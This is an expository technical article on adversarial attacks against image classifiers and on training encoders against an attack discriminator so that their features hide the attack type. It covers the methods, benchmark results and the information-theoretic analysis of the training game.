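# Training image encoders against an attack discriminator so that their features do not reveal the type of adversarial attack

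## Adversarial attacks and why defences fail on attacks they were not trained on

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually slight change to an input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers know many ways to compute such changes for images, and a defence built to stop one often does little against another. Attack-invariant feature learning tries to solve this problem by training an encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, against a second network that predicts from those numbers which attack produced the image. Training continues until the second network does no better than guessing. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* to protect against attacks that the defender has never seen.

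### Classifiers, features and losses

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one label from a fixed set. Two collections of small images recur in this research: MNIST, which holds 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass the image through a series of layers. The earlier layers produce a list of numbers, called features, which the later layers take as input. An encoder is any network, or part of a network, that computes features. It can also be separate from the classifier and pass its features to a decoder, a network that builds an image from them.

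The last layer of a classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, its logit. The softmax function converts the $K$ logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy measures how badly these probabilities fit the truth. If the correct class is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. If the target is itself a set of probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$, the loss is $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. Training a network means computing the gradient of the loss (the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest) and moving the weights slightly in the opposite direction, many thousands of times.

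### Attacks and their budgets

An attacker can use the same gradient with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to move. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the goal formally. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier $g$ correctly puts in class $c$. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq c, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

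The label must be wrong, and $x'$ must still be a valid image of $d$ pixel values. The middle condition limits the size of the change to the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen in advance.

A budget must be stated with a norm, the rule for measuring the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, $L_1$ is the sum of all the changes, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. The norms are also not interchangeable. Typical budgets for a 784-pixel MNIST image are 0.3 in $L_\infty$ or 2 in $L_2$, and each allows changes that the other excludes. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 meets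 the first budget but gives an $L_2$ distance of 8.4, about four times the second. Turning four pixels from black to white gives an $L_2$ distance of exactly 2, which meets the second budget, but an $L_\infty$ distance of 1, more than three times the first.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

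$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy loss and $y$ is the correct label. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should get brighter or darker, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the attack's success by how these small changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

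Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects it each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and iterate

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any image outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. Under $L_\infty$, this means clipping each pixel. Their MNIST attack takes 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM moves in a single direction. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats PGD as the standard reference attack for $L_\infty$.

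Zhou and colleagues call both of these pixel-constrained attacks, because they alter pixel values directly, across the whole image, without regard to the shapes in it. The same group takes in several others:

- CW, the attack of Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that lasts until a wrong class's logit overtakes the right one's.
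- DDN (decoupling direction and norm), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, introduced, finds similarly small $L_2$ changes much faster: it widens the allowed radius whenever the current image fails to fool the classifier and narrows it whenever the image succeeds.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, alters only the few pixels with most influence on a target class. On digits it succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels.
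- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two further attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

Spatially constrained attacks mimic distortion or vandalism. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao et al., 2018) describes spatial transformation (STA, also called StAdv), which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours and so seldom leaves a visible pattern of noise. The faster Wasserstein attack (FWA) measures the size of a perturbation by how much brightness it moves and how far. Robust physical perturbations (RP2) are patches that an attacker can print and stick on a real object, such as a road sign. The grouping is loose, since a printed patch overwrites pixel values as PGD does, but only within a small area.

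### Defences, and what the attacker knows

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

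The inner part finds the most damaging change $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$, in practice by running PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed inputs. An MNIST network trained this way classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest PGD attack tested. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 45.8% under the strongest PGD attack and 87.3% on clean images. Adversarial training remains the most reliable defence, according to *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

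A pre-processing defence puts another network in front of the classifier to clean the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. One cleaning network can therefore serve several classifiers without retraining them. It usually learns from pairs of attacked and clean images, so it too depends on the attacks used to make those pairs.

How well a defence works depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the network or build adversarial examples on a substitute, since such examples tend to fool other networks too. Some defences pre-process the input with a cleaner before it reaches the classifier. An oblivious attack on such a defence targets only the classifier, even if the attacker has full white-box access to that classifier. An adaptive attack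 targets the whole system, for example by computing gradients through the cleaner and the classifier together. High accuracy under oblivious attack is therefore weak evidence of security, because the combined system may have just as many adversarial examples as the classifier alone, but different ones.

Every such test also gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that nobody can search the entire region within the budget, so a better attack may lower the measured accuracy. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and cut the accuracy of 13 of them by over ten percentage points.

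### Training on one attack

Adversarial training uses one algorithm to search one set of allowed changes, and an attack that uses a different algorithm can defeat it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large budget had no robustness to PGD, because FGSM produces such a narrow range of images that the network overfits to them. A larger budget can also defeat the defence. The accuracy of their PGD-trained MNIST network fell sharply soon after the attack budget exceeded the 0.3 used in training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others, and that training at a higher budget reduces accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks.

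The clearest figures are for changes in the attack's norm. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained a small three-layer network on MNIST three times, each time using PGD under a different norm: $L_1$ (budget 10), $L_2$ (budget 2) and $L_\infty$ (budget 0.3). They then attacked each version in several ways. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly, in results from 2022–23.

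| Attack at test time | No defence | Trained on $L_1$ PGD | Trained on $L_2$ PGD | Trained on $L_\infty$ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 84.4 |
| $L_1$ PGD | 95.5 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 44.0 |
| $L_2$ PGD | 1.8 | 17.7 | 63.5 | 10.0 |
| $L_\infty$ PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 59.2 |
| CW ($L_2$) | 4.4 | 6.9 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| AutoAttack ($L_\infty$) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 55.0 |

The network trained on $L_2$ PGD classifies 63.5% of images correctly under that attack but only 2.2% under $L_\infty$ PGD. The network trained on $L_\infty$ PGD scores 59.2% under its own attack and 10.0% under $L_2$ PGD. It also scores 44.0% under $L_1$ PGD, well below the undefended network's 95.5%. The $L_1$ column is weaker evidence than it seems, because the $L_1$ attack at this budget barely reduces an undefended network's accuracy, so training on it could not teach much. Some protection does carry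 over to other attacks, since the $L_\infty$ network also resists AutoAttack, which shares its norm and budget, and CW, which does not.

An attacker, however, can try every attack and keep whichever works. Union accuracy accounts for this by measuring the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under every attack in a set. It cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging single attack, and it is often lower because different attacks cause errors on different images. The $L_\infty$ network's union accuracy was 2.7% across eight attacks, two of which were harder settings of others in the set, although its accuracy under each attack alone was at least 10%.

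Ibrahim and colleagues give two reasons why defences fail on attacks they were not trained on. First, the regions of allowed perturbations under different norms overlap only partly, as the four-white-pixel example suggests. Second, different attacks maximise different losses. Even under one norm, a network's accuracy against PGD can rise while its accuracy against CW falls as it trains on $L_2$ PGD.

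A defence sometimes works against attacks it was not trained on. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks scored 66.6% under $L_2$ PGD, where the budget was only 0.5, and 39.5% under the $L_\infty$ attack it was trained on. But a network trained on $L_2$ attacks scored only 9.7% under $L_\infty$ PGD, and a more carefully tuned $L_\infty$ network scored 12.1% against spatial transformation. Weak testing can also make a defence seem to transfer better than it does. Mądry and colleagues reported quite good accuracy for their MNIST network under $L_2$ changes as large as 4.5, but Rony and colleagues measured 67.3% for the same defence at a budget of 1.5.

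Recent work finds the same pattern in deepfake and malware detectors. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five deepfake detectors trained on PGD attacks. PGD succeeded against them at most 0.3% of the time, while FGSM succeeded 7% to 43% of the time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training malware detectors on one family of attacks did not generalise to another.

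Training on several attacks at once helps only partly. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained their MNIST network on clean images and all three PGD norms together, union accuracy was 55.5% on the attacks used in training and 1.2% on the full set of attacks. Much of the fall comes from one attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, larger than any used in training, so the comparison is harsh. But attackers do not keep to the defender's budgets, and a defender cannot train on attacks that have not been invented yet.

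Zhou and colleagues therefore propose training the encoder to discard whatever distinguishes one attack from another. They assume that each attack leaves different traces in an image but that all of them preserve its content. If the features keep only that shared content, a defence built on them should also work against attacks it was not trained on.

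## What an attack type is and whether an image reveals it

Whether attacks leave different traces can be tested, but only once somebody has decided which attacks count as different.

### Choosing the labels

An attack type is a defender's label for a way of making adversarial examples. It covers the algorithm and any settings the defender chooses to distinguish. PGD, for instance, needs a norm, a budget, a step size, a number of steps, a loss and a model to attack, and the label can include any or none of these.

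*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack as a function $A(\{\varphi\}, \{\psi\})$, where the $\varphi$ are design choices, such as whether the attack uses gradients or whether one perturbation has to work on many images, and the $\psi$ are numbers, such as the budget. Its labels ignore the numbers, so PGD is a single type at any budget. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) also gives PGD one label at three budgets, but counts CW under $L_2$ and CW under $L_\infty$ as two types. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) counts each budget as a separate type. *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2023) also includes the attacked model in the type, so three algorithms,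 five models and twenty settings give 300 types.

These choices determine what an encoder has to hide. Let $z$ stand for the features, and let $w_b$ be the share of PGD training images made with budget $b$. If all of PGD carries one label, its features follow the mixture

$$p(z \mid \text{PGD}) = \sum_b w_b \, p(z \mid \text{PGD}, b),$$

and invariance to attack type requires only that this mixture match the one for every other attack. Suppose that half of the PGD images and half of the CW images are heavily altered, and that one feature equals 1 for heavy alterations and 0 for light ones. That feature has the same distribution under both attacks. It reveals nothing about the type, although it reveals the strength completely. Finer labels would rule such a feature out, but they spread the training data thinly: Guo and colleagues had 3,200 training images for each of 15 types and only 160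 for each of 300.

### Hard cases

An attack's budget can be easy to identify from an image, even when a single label for all budgets seems natural. PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and PGD with a budget of 8/255 are the same program with one number changed, and the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. In the 300-type test of Guo and colleagues, where guessing would score 0.3%, a classifier correctly identified the algorithm, model and budget together for 99% of FGSM digits and 81% of PGD digits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 94% and 63%. FGSM does best presumably because it changes almost every pixel by exactly the budget. The CW attacks varied in confidence instead, which is roughly the margin by which the wrong class must lead, and accuracy fell to 13% on digits and 26% on photographs.

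Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, got a different result for digits. Their classifier chose between three FGSM budgets (0.03, 0.1 and 0.2) with about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with 32% on MNIST, which is no better than chance. They suggest that the attacked MNIST images were too similar. This is hard to believe, because the three budgets turn a black background into very different greys. Guo and colleagues succeeded on the same digits, so it is more likely that this classifier failed to learn.

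Targeted and untargeted PGD use the same algorithm, norm and budget but different losses. Each step of the targeted version lowers the loss on a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss on the correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that attacks with different losses can produce different perturbations, which is a reason to give the two versions separate labels. But a network might distinguish them by the wrong class alone, without using any other difference in the noise. Nicholson and Emanuele found that untargeted attacks turned pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, into one particular wrong class more often than any other, and that this class was the same for PGD and for Square, a random search that uses no gradients. An attacker who picks targets at random would spread the errors evenly over the classes. A discriminator could use this difference to identify the attack type,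 and an encoder trained to hide it would have to suppress evidence for the wrong class. That would improve the defence, but it has little to do with hiding traces specific to an algorithm.

An attack can also fail. The version of CW that Ibrahim and colleagues ran stops by default when its search gets stuck, so some of its output is almost identical to the clean image. Such an image is of type CW if the type is defined by the program that made it, but it has no type if only adversarial examples have one, because the classifier still labels it correctly. A discriminator can't reliably identify an attack that barely changed the image, so keeping these images makes the features look more invariant to attack type than they are. Dotter and colleagues and Nicholson and Emanuele kept only images that fooled the attacked model. Ambati and colleagues were less strict, with the weaker attacks in their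 collection succeeding at least 65% of the time.

The attacked model is the setting that defenders most easily forget. Most attacks follow the gradients of one network, so the perturbation depends on that network too. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, attacked 135 networks that differed in architecture, filter size, activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) and the share of weights set to zero. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, they trained a small network to predict the other three properties, each with three possible values, from PGD perturbations under $L_\infty$. Its accuracy was 95.1%, against 33% by chance. For Square, accuracy was 44.4%, as expected, because that attack never computes a gradient.

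A label such as "PGD" therefore covers many kinds of image that a network can distinguish. If a defender generates all the PGD images against one network and all the CW images against another, the discriminator can succeed by recognising which network was attacked. But most of what identifies the algorithm seems to carry over between models. A classifier that Ambati and colleagues trained on attacks against one network identified the attack correctly 67% to 74% of the time when tested on attacks against another, compared with 73% to 75% when the network was the same.

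An attack's norm may matter more than its algorithm. The reader that Yao and colleagues trained on one attack worked best on others with the same norm. PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack under $L_\infty$ formed one group, and PGD, CW and AutoAttack under $L_2$ formed another. Their reader predicted properties of the attacked model, so this is only indirect evidence about attack types. Still, it suggests that a defender who treats PGD under all norms as one type is grouping rather different attacks.

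### Reading the type from an image

The simplest test is to train an ordinary image classifier on attacked images, with the attack as the label. Dotter and colleagues did this with FGSM, CW and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the boundary between classes as flat and moves the image across it. They attacked three architectures and trained a network of six convolutional and two fully connected layers on the resulting images. When all three attacks used the $L_2$ norm, the network identified the attack for 70% to 78% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the architecture, where chance is 33%. It recognised at least 97% of FGSM images but was much less reliable on the other two attacks. It separately identified the attacked architecture for 50% to 83% of CIFAR-10 images and 84% to 100% of digits.

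The network may have learned only to measure how much noise an image contained. Dotter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing images with perturbations of similar size, but the groups were too unequal to support a conclusion.

The perturbation is a small signal on top of a large one, and a classifier that sees only the sum has to find it. Souri and colleagues therefore tried to isolate it first. Their system, REDRL, begins with a network $G$ that reconstructs the clean image from the attacked one. Three penalties keep the reconstruction close to the original: one on pixel differences, one on differences in the features of a separate pretrained network, and one that applies when a fixed classifier no longer recognises the picture. The system subtracts the reconstruction from its input,

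$$r = x' - G(x'),$$

and passes this residual, together with $x'$, to a second network that names the attack. Both networks train together, so errors in naming the attack also change $G$. The test had six classes: clean images, PGD, DeepFool, the two forms of CW, and a patch confined to a small square.

On CIFAR-10, the attacked image alone gave 57.5% accuracy, and adding the residual raised this to 94.2%. Some of the gain came from recognising clean images, since the image-only network got only 12% of them right. But the unweighted average over the five attacks also rose, from 59% to 94%. The reconstructions undid much of the damage from the attacks. A classifier that got 2.1% of PGD images right got 90.9% of their reconstructions right. However, the attacks were oblivious, meaning that they were computed without regard to $G$.

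Nicholson and Emanuele obtained a residual without training anything, by compressing each attacked image with JPEG, which tends to discard faint detail, and subtracting the result from the image. They tested 17 attack types on a ten-class subset of ImageNet: FGSM, Square and two forms of PGD at four budgets each, plus one patch attack. A network trained on the JPEG residuals identified the type correctly 85.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for one trained on the attacked images and 6% for chance. The 54.8% figure is uncertain because it varied by about 16 points between training runs.

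Ambati and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with more than 180,000 images from 13 attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. The best of eleven standard image classifiers identified the attack 73.2% of the time, and their own system, which estimates the perturbation first, reached 80.1%. Four of the 13 attacks raise both figures because they are ordinary image distortions (Gaussian noise, blur, salt-and-pepper noise and reduced contrast), which the system recognised nearly every time. Most of its errors were among DeepFool, CW and NewtonFool, which all search for very small changes.

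The table shows these results alongside the accuracy from true perturbations, where the studies measured it. The tasks differ across rows, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Study and task | Attacked image (%) | Estimated perturbation (%) | True perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10, five attacks or clean | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet, five attacks or clean | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 |
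| Nicholson and Emanuele, 17 types | 54.8 | 85.1 | 99.4 |
| Ambati and colleagues, 13 attacks | 73.2 | 80.1 | not given |
| Yao and colleagues, properties of a model attacked with PGD | 66.6 | 83.2 | 95.1 |

The last column describes a situation that no defender is in, because the true perturbation is the difference between the attacked image and a clean original that the defender does not have. The middle column is more telling. At test time each estimate comes from the attacked image alone, and processing an image cannot add information about how somebody made it. If $T$ is the attack type, $x'$ the attacked image and $r(x')$ the estimate, then

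$$I(T; r(x')) \leq I(T; x'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The images of Souri and colleagues therefore contained enough to name the attack in 94% of cases, even though a standard network trained on them managed 57.5%. A discriminator's failure to find the type is thus poor evidence that the type is not there.

Larger perturbations are easier to identify. The system of Ambati and colleagues recognised 74.9% of FGSM images at a budget of 2/255 and 94.5% at 16/255, and Nicholson and Emanuele found that most errors occurred at small budgets. When they added four closely spaced budgets for PGD under $L_2$, accuracy from JPEG residuals fell from 85.1% to 72.1%, while accuracy from true perturbations fell only from 99.4% to 97.2%. Large perturbations also help explain how Guo and colleagues identified the algorithm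 and attacked model together, 15 types in all, for more than 95% of ImageNet images without estimating the perturbation. Their FGSM and PGD budgets ran up to 200/255, nearly four fifths of the brightness range.

### The attack classifier of Ibrahim and colleagues

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose defence penalises unequal losses across attacks, first checked that their attacks produce different distributions. They attacked the airplane images in CIFAR-10 in nine ways, using a network already trained to resist PGD, and subtracted the clean image from each attacked one. To classify these differences by attack, they took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet photographs and retrained only its last, linear layer. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. The classifier was correct 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% by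 chance.

That is lower than the 99.4% that Nicholson and Emanuele got from true perturbations, but the test was harder. Several of the nine attacks were the same algorithm at two settings. The researchers also standardised each perturbation separately, which removes its overall size, so the classifier had to rely on the pattern. The result is therefore better evidence that attacks leave distinct traces than a higher score that might reflect the amount of noise. With only five attacks to choose from, accuracy rose to 66.3%.

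For seven of the nine attacks, the classifier assigned the correct attack a higher probability than any other. One exception was CW at its weaker setting, which the classifier mistook for the stronger setting or for AutoAttack. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to the early stopping described above, and the stronger setting, which avoids it, was easier to recognise. The other exception was DeepFool at its stronger setting, which the classifier mistook for PGD. Both attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and left the attacked network with almost the same accuracy, 46.3% and 47.3%. AutoAttack had the same budget but caused no such confusion, so the budget cannot be the whole explanation. A new classifier trained only on DeepFool and PGD was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two distributions therefore differ but overlap a good deal, so an encoder would have little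 distinguishing information to remove.

Image generators also leave traces of this kind. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) use a small network to identify, with 98.9% accuracy, which of 25 generative models produced an image. The network relies on local, low-level patterns. The type of an attack is harder to identify because the underlying image is an ordinary photograph and only the faint change to it carries the trace.

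### Reading the type from features

An attack discriminator reads an encoder's features, not the image or the perturbation, and the encoder may already have discarded the traces of the attack. If $z = E(x')$ are the features, the inequality above becomes $I(T; z) \leq I(T; x')$, which limits how much the features can reveal about the attack type but doesn't guarantee that they reveal anything. A classifier's features might separate cats from dogs without showing whether PGD or CW had altered the picture, in which case adversarial training against a discriminator would have nothing to remove.

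*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. The study used a frozen encoder trained by SimCLR, a method that teaches a network, without class labels, to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. A single linear layer was then trained to identify which of eight attacks had been used from the encoder's 2,048 features. The attacks, all on ImageNet pictures, included PGD under two norms, CW, spatial transformation and a change of colours. The layer was right 27.1% of the time with five examples of each attack and more than 40% of the time with 25, compared with 12.5% by chance.

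Features from an ordinary classifier, trained with labels on the same photographs, did worse by 7.7 and 11.8 points, scoring about 19% and 30%, which is still above chance. These features therefore carry some information about the attack, and a linear layer can pick it up from a handful of examples. A larger discriminator with thousands of examples might extract more, so these figures are best taken as a lower limit.

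For each filter in the attacked classifier, Souri and colleagues computed how strongly the loss on an image depends on the filter's weights, and compared this with the filter's average over ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, PGD, the patch attack and CW under $L_2$ produced unusual values mostly in the last layers, DeepFool in the early ones, and CW under $L_\infty$ almost everywhere, so different attacks evidently disturb different parts of a network. But these results are averages over a whole test set and describe gradients with respect to weights, so they do not show that the attack can be identified from the features of a single image.

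There is therefore a strong case that attack types can be identified from images, and a weaker case that they can be identified from features, which probably depends on the encoder. The last layers of a classifier need to keep little information beyond the class. An encoder whose features a decoder uses to rebuild the image has to keep much more, so faint traces of the attack are more likely to survive in those features.

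## The training game between the encoder and the attack discriminator

The attack discriminator predicts the attack type from the encoder's features, and its errors indicate how much information about the attack type remains in them. Attack-invariant training uses those errors to update the encoder. The two networks train in turns on opposing losses, so researchers call the procedure a game and the networks its players.

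### The two losses

Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of images attacked in each of $K$ ways. The attack discriminator $D$ takes the features $z = E(x')$ of an attacked image and computes $K$ logits, which a softmax converts into probabilities $D_1(z), \dots, D_K(z)$, one for each attack type. The correct answer is a one-hot label, with 1 in the position of the attack used on the image and 0 elsewhere. If the types are FGSM, PGD, CW and spatial transformation, in that order, the label of a PGD image is (0, 1, 0, 0).

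The discriminator's loss is the cross-entropy against these labels, averaged over the training images:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_k}\big[\log D_k(z)\big],$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution of the features of images attacked with type $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. With four types, a discriminator that is always right and fully confident has a loss of 0. One that always answers 1/4 has a loss of $\log 4$, about 1.39.

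The encoder's loss uses the same predictions but replaces the one-hot label with the confusion target, a list in which every entry is $1/K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{att} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_k}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log D_j(z)\Big].$$

If the discriminator outputs (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) for the PGD image, its own loss on that image is 0.36 and the encoder's is 1.82. The encoder's loss would fall to 1.39 if all four probabilities were 1/4. The encoder's target is the same for every image, so only the discriminator's loss uses attack labels.

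Zhou and colleagues repeat the following steps on small batches of images until the encoder stops changing:

1. Compute the features of a batch of attacked images, the discriminator's predictions and both losses.
2. Move the encoder's weights one step in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{att}$. The gradient passes back through the discriminator to reach the encoder, but the discriminator's weights stay fixed.
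3. Move the discriminator's weights one step in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}_D$, with the encoder fixed.

The last two steps are separate because an encoder updated to lower $\mathcal{L}_D$ would learn features that make the attack type easier to identify. In the full method, the encoder's step also lowers two other losses, one for rebuilding the clean image and one that keeps the features close to a Gaussian distribution.

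### Where the game comes from

The game comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN's generator turns random noise into a picture, and its discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real. The generator trains to raise that estimate for its own pictures, ideally until the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every picture, real or generated.

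*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to features. It addresses domain adaptation, in which a classifier learns from labelled images in one domain, such as computer-generated images, and must then work on another, such as photographs, for which it has only unlabelled images. A second classifier predicts an image's domain from its features, and the encoder trains to make that prediction fail. The method is motivated by a theorem that bounds the error on the new domain by a sum of terms, mainly the error on the old domain, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both. Hiding the domain reduces only the second of these. In a small demonstration, the labelled data formed two interlocking half-moons and the unlabelled data were a copy rotated by 35 degrees.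 The adversarially trained network classified both sets perfectly, while an ordinary network with the same layers made mistakes on the rotated set.

Ganin and colleagues trained the encoder to raise the domain classifier's loss directly. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015), Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues trained the encoder to bring the domain classifier's output close to uniform, which they called domain confusion. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ is the domain confusion loss with attack types in place of domains.

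Early versions of the game dealt with two domains at a time. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) extended it to attributes with many values, such as five lighting directions in photographs of faces. One discriminator with a softmax output handles all the values, whereas the number of pairwise comparisons between distributions grows with the square of the number of values. The encoder also received the attribute as an input, so it could, for instance, brighten a picture labelled as dark. A defence against attacks cannot do this, because the type of attack that produced the image is unknown.

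All these methods see examples of every domain during training. Handling unseen attacks is closer to domain generalisation, in which the training data doesn't include the target domain. In *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2018) aligned several known domains and then matched the aligned features to a chosen distribution, hoping that features from an unknown domain would fit it too. They aligned the domains using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from averages of transformed features, and used adversarial training only to match the chosen distribution. Zhao, Gong and colleagues instead used a discriminator to match several domains in *Domain Generalization via Entropy Regularization*. Zhou and colleagues cite Li and Pan's paper when they warn that features aligned across known attacks may fail on very different ones.

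### The optimum

What the game achieves at its best can be stated in terms of mutual information and of divergences between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. For example, the divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.37, while the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.51.

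Hold the encoder fixed and consider all the images that share the features $z$. Attack type $k$ produced a share

$$P_k(z) = \frac{p_k(z)}{\sum_j p_j(z)}$$

of them. The discriminator's average loss on these images splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k P_k(z) \log D_k(z) = H\big(P(z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(z) \,\|\, D(z)\big).$$

The first part is the entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$, which measures how uncertain the attack type is once the features are known and which the discriminator cannot change. The second part is zero exactly when $D(z) = P(z)$, so the best discriminator outputs the true shares. Xie and colleagues prove this for any discrete attribute, as do Roy and Boddeti (2019) in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*.

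Averaged over all features, the best discriminator's loss is the uncertainty about the type $T$ that remains once the features $Z$ are known, written $H(T \mid Z)$. Without the features, the uncertainty is $\log K$, because all $K$ types are equally common. The difference between the two is the mutual information $I(T;Z)$, and therefore

$$\min_D \mathcal{L}_D = \log K - I(T;Z).$$

The discriminator's loss thus measures what the features reveal. At 0 they reveal the type completely, and at $\log K$ they reveal nothing.

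Writing out the mutual information in terms of the feature distributions gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$I(T;Z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K p_k.$$

This divergence compares each distribution with their shared mixture rather than directly with the others (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). *Generative Adversarial Nets* gives the result for two distributions, and *Multinomial Adversarial Networks for Multi-Domain Text Classification* (2018) derives it for any number. *Rethinking Domain Generalization* (2023) confirms that the minimum occurs if and only if all the distributions coincide.

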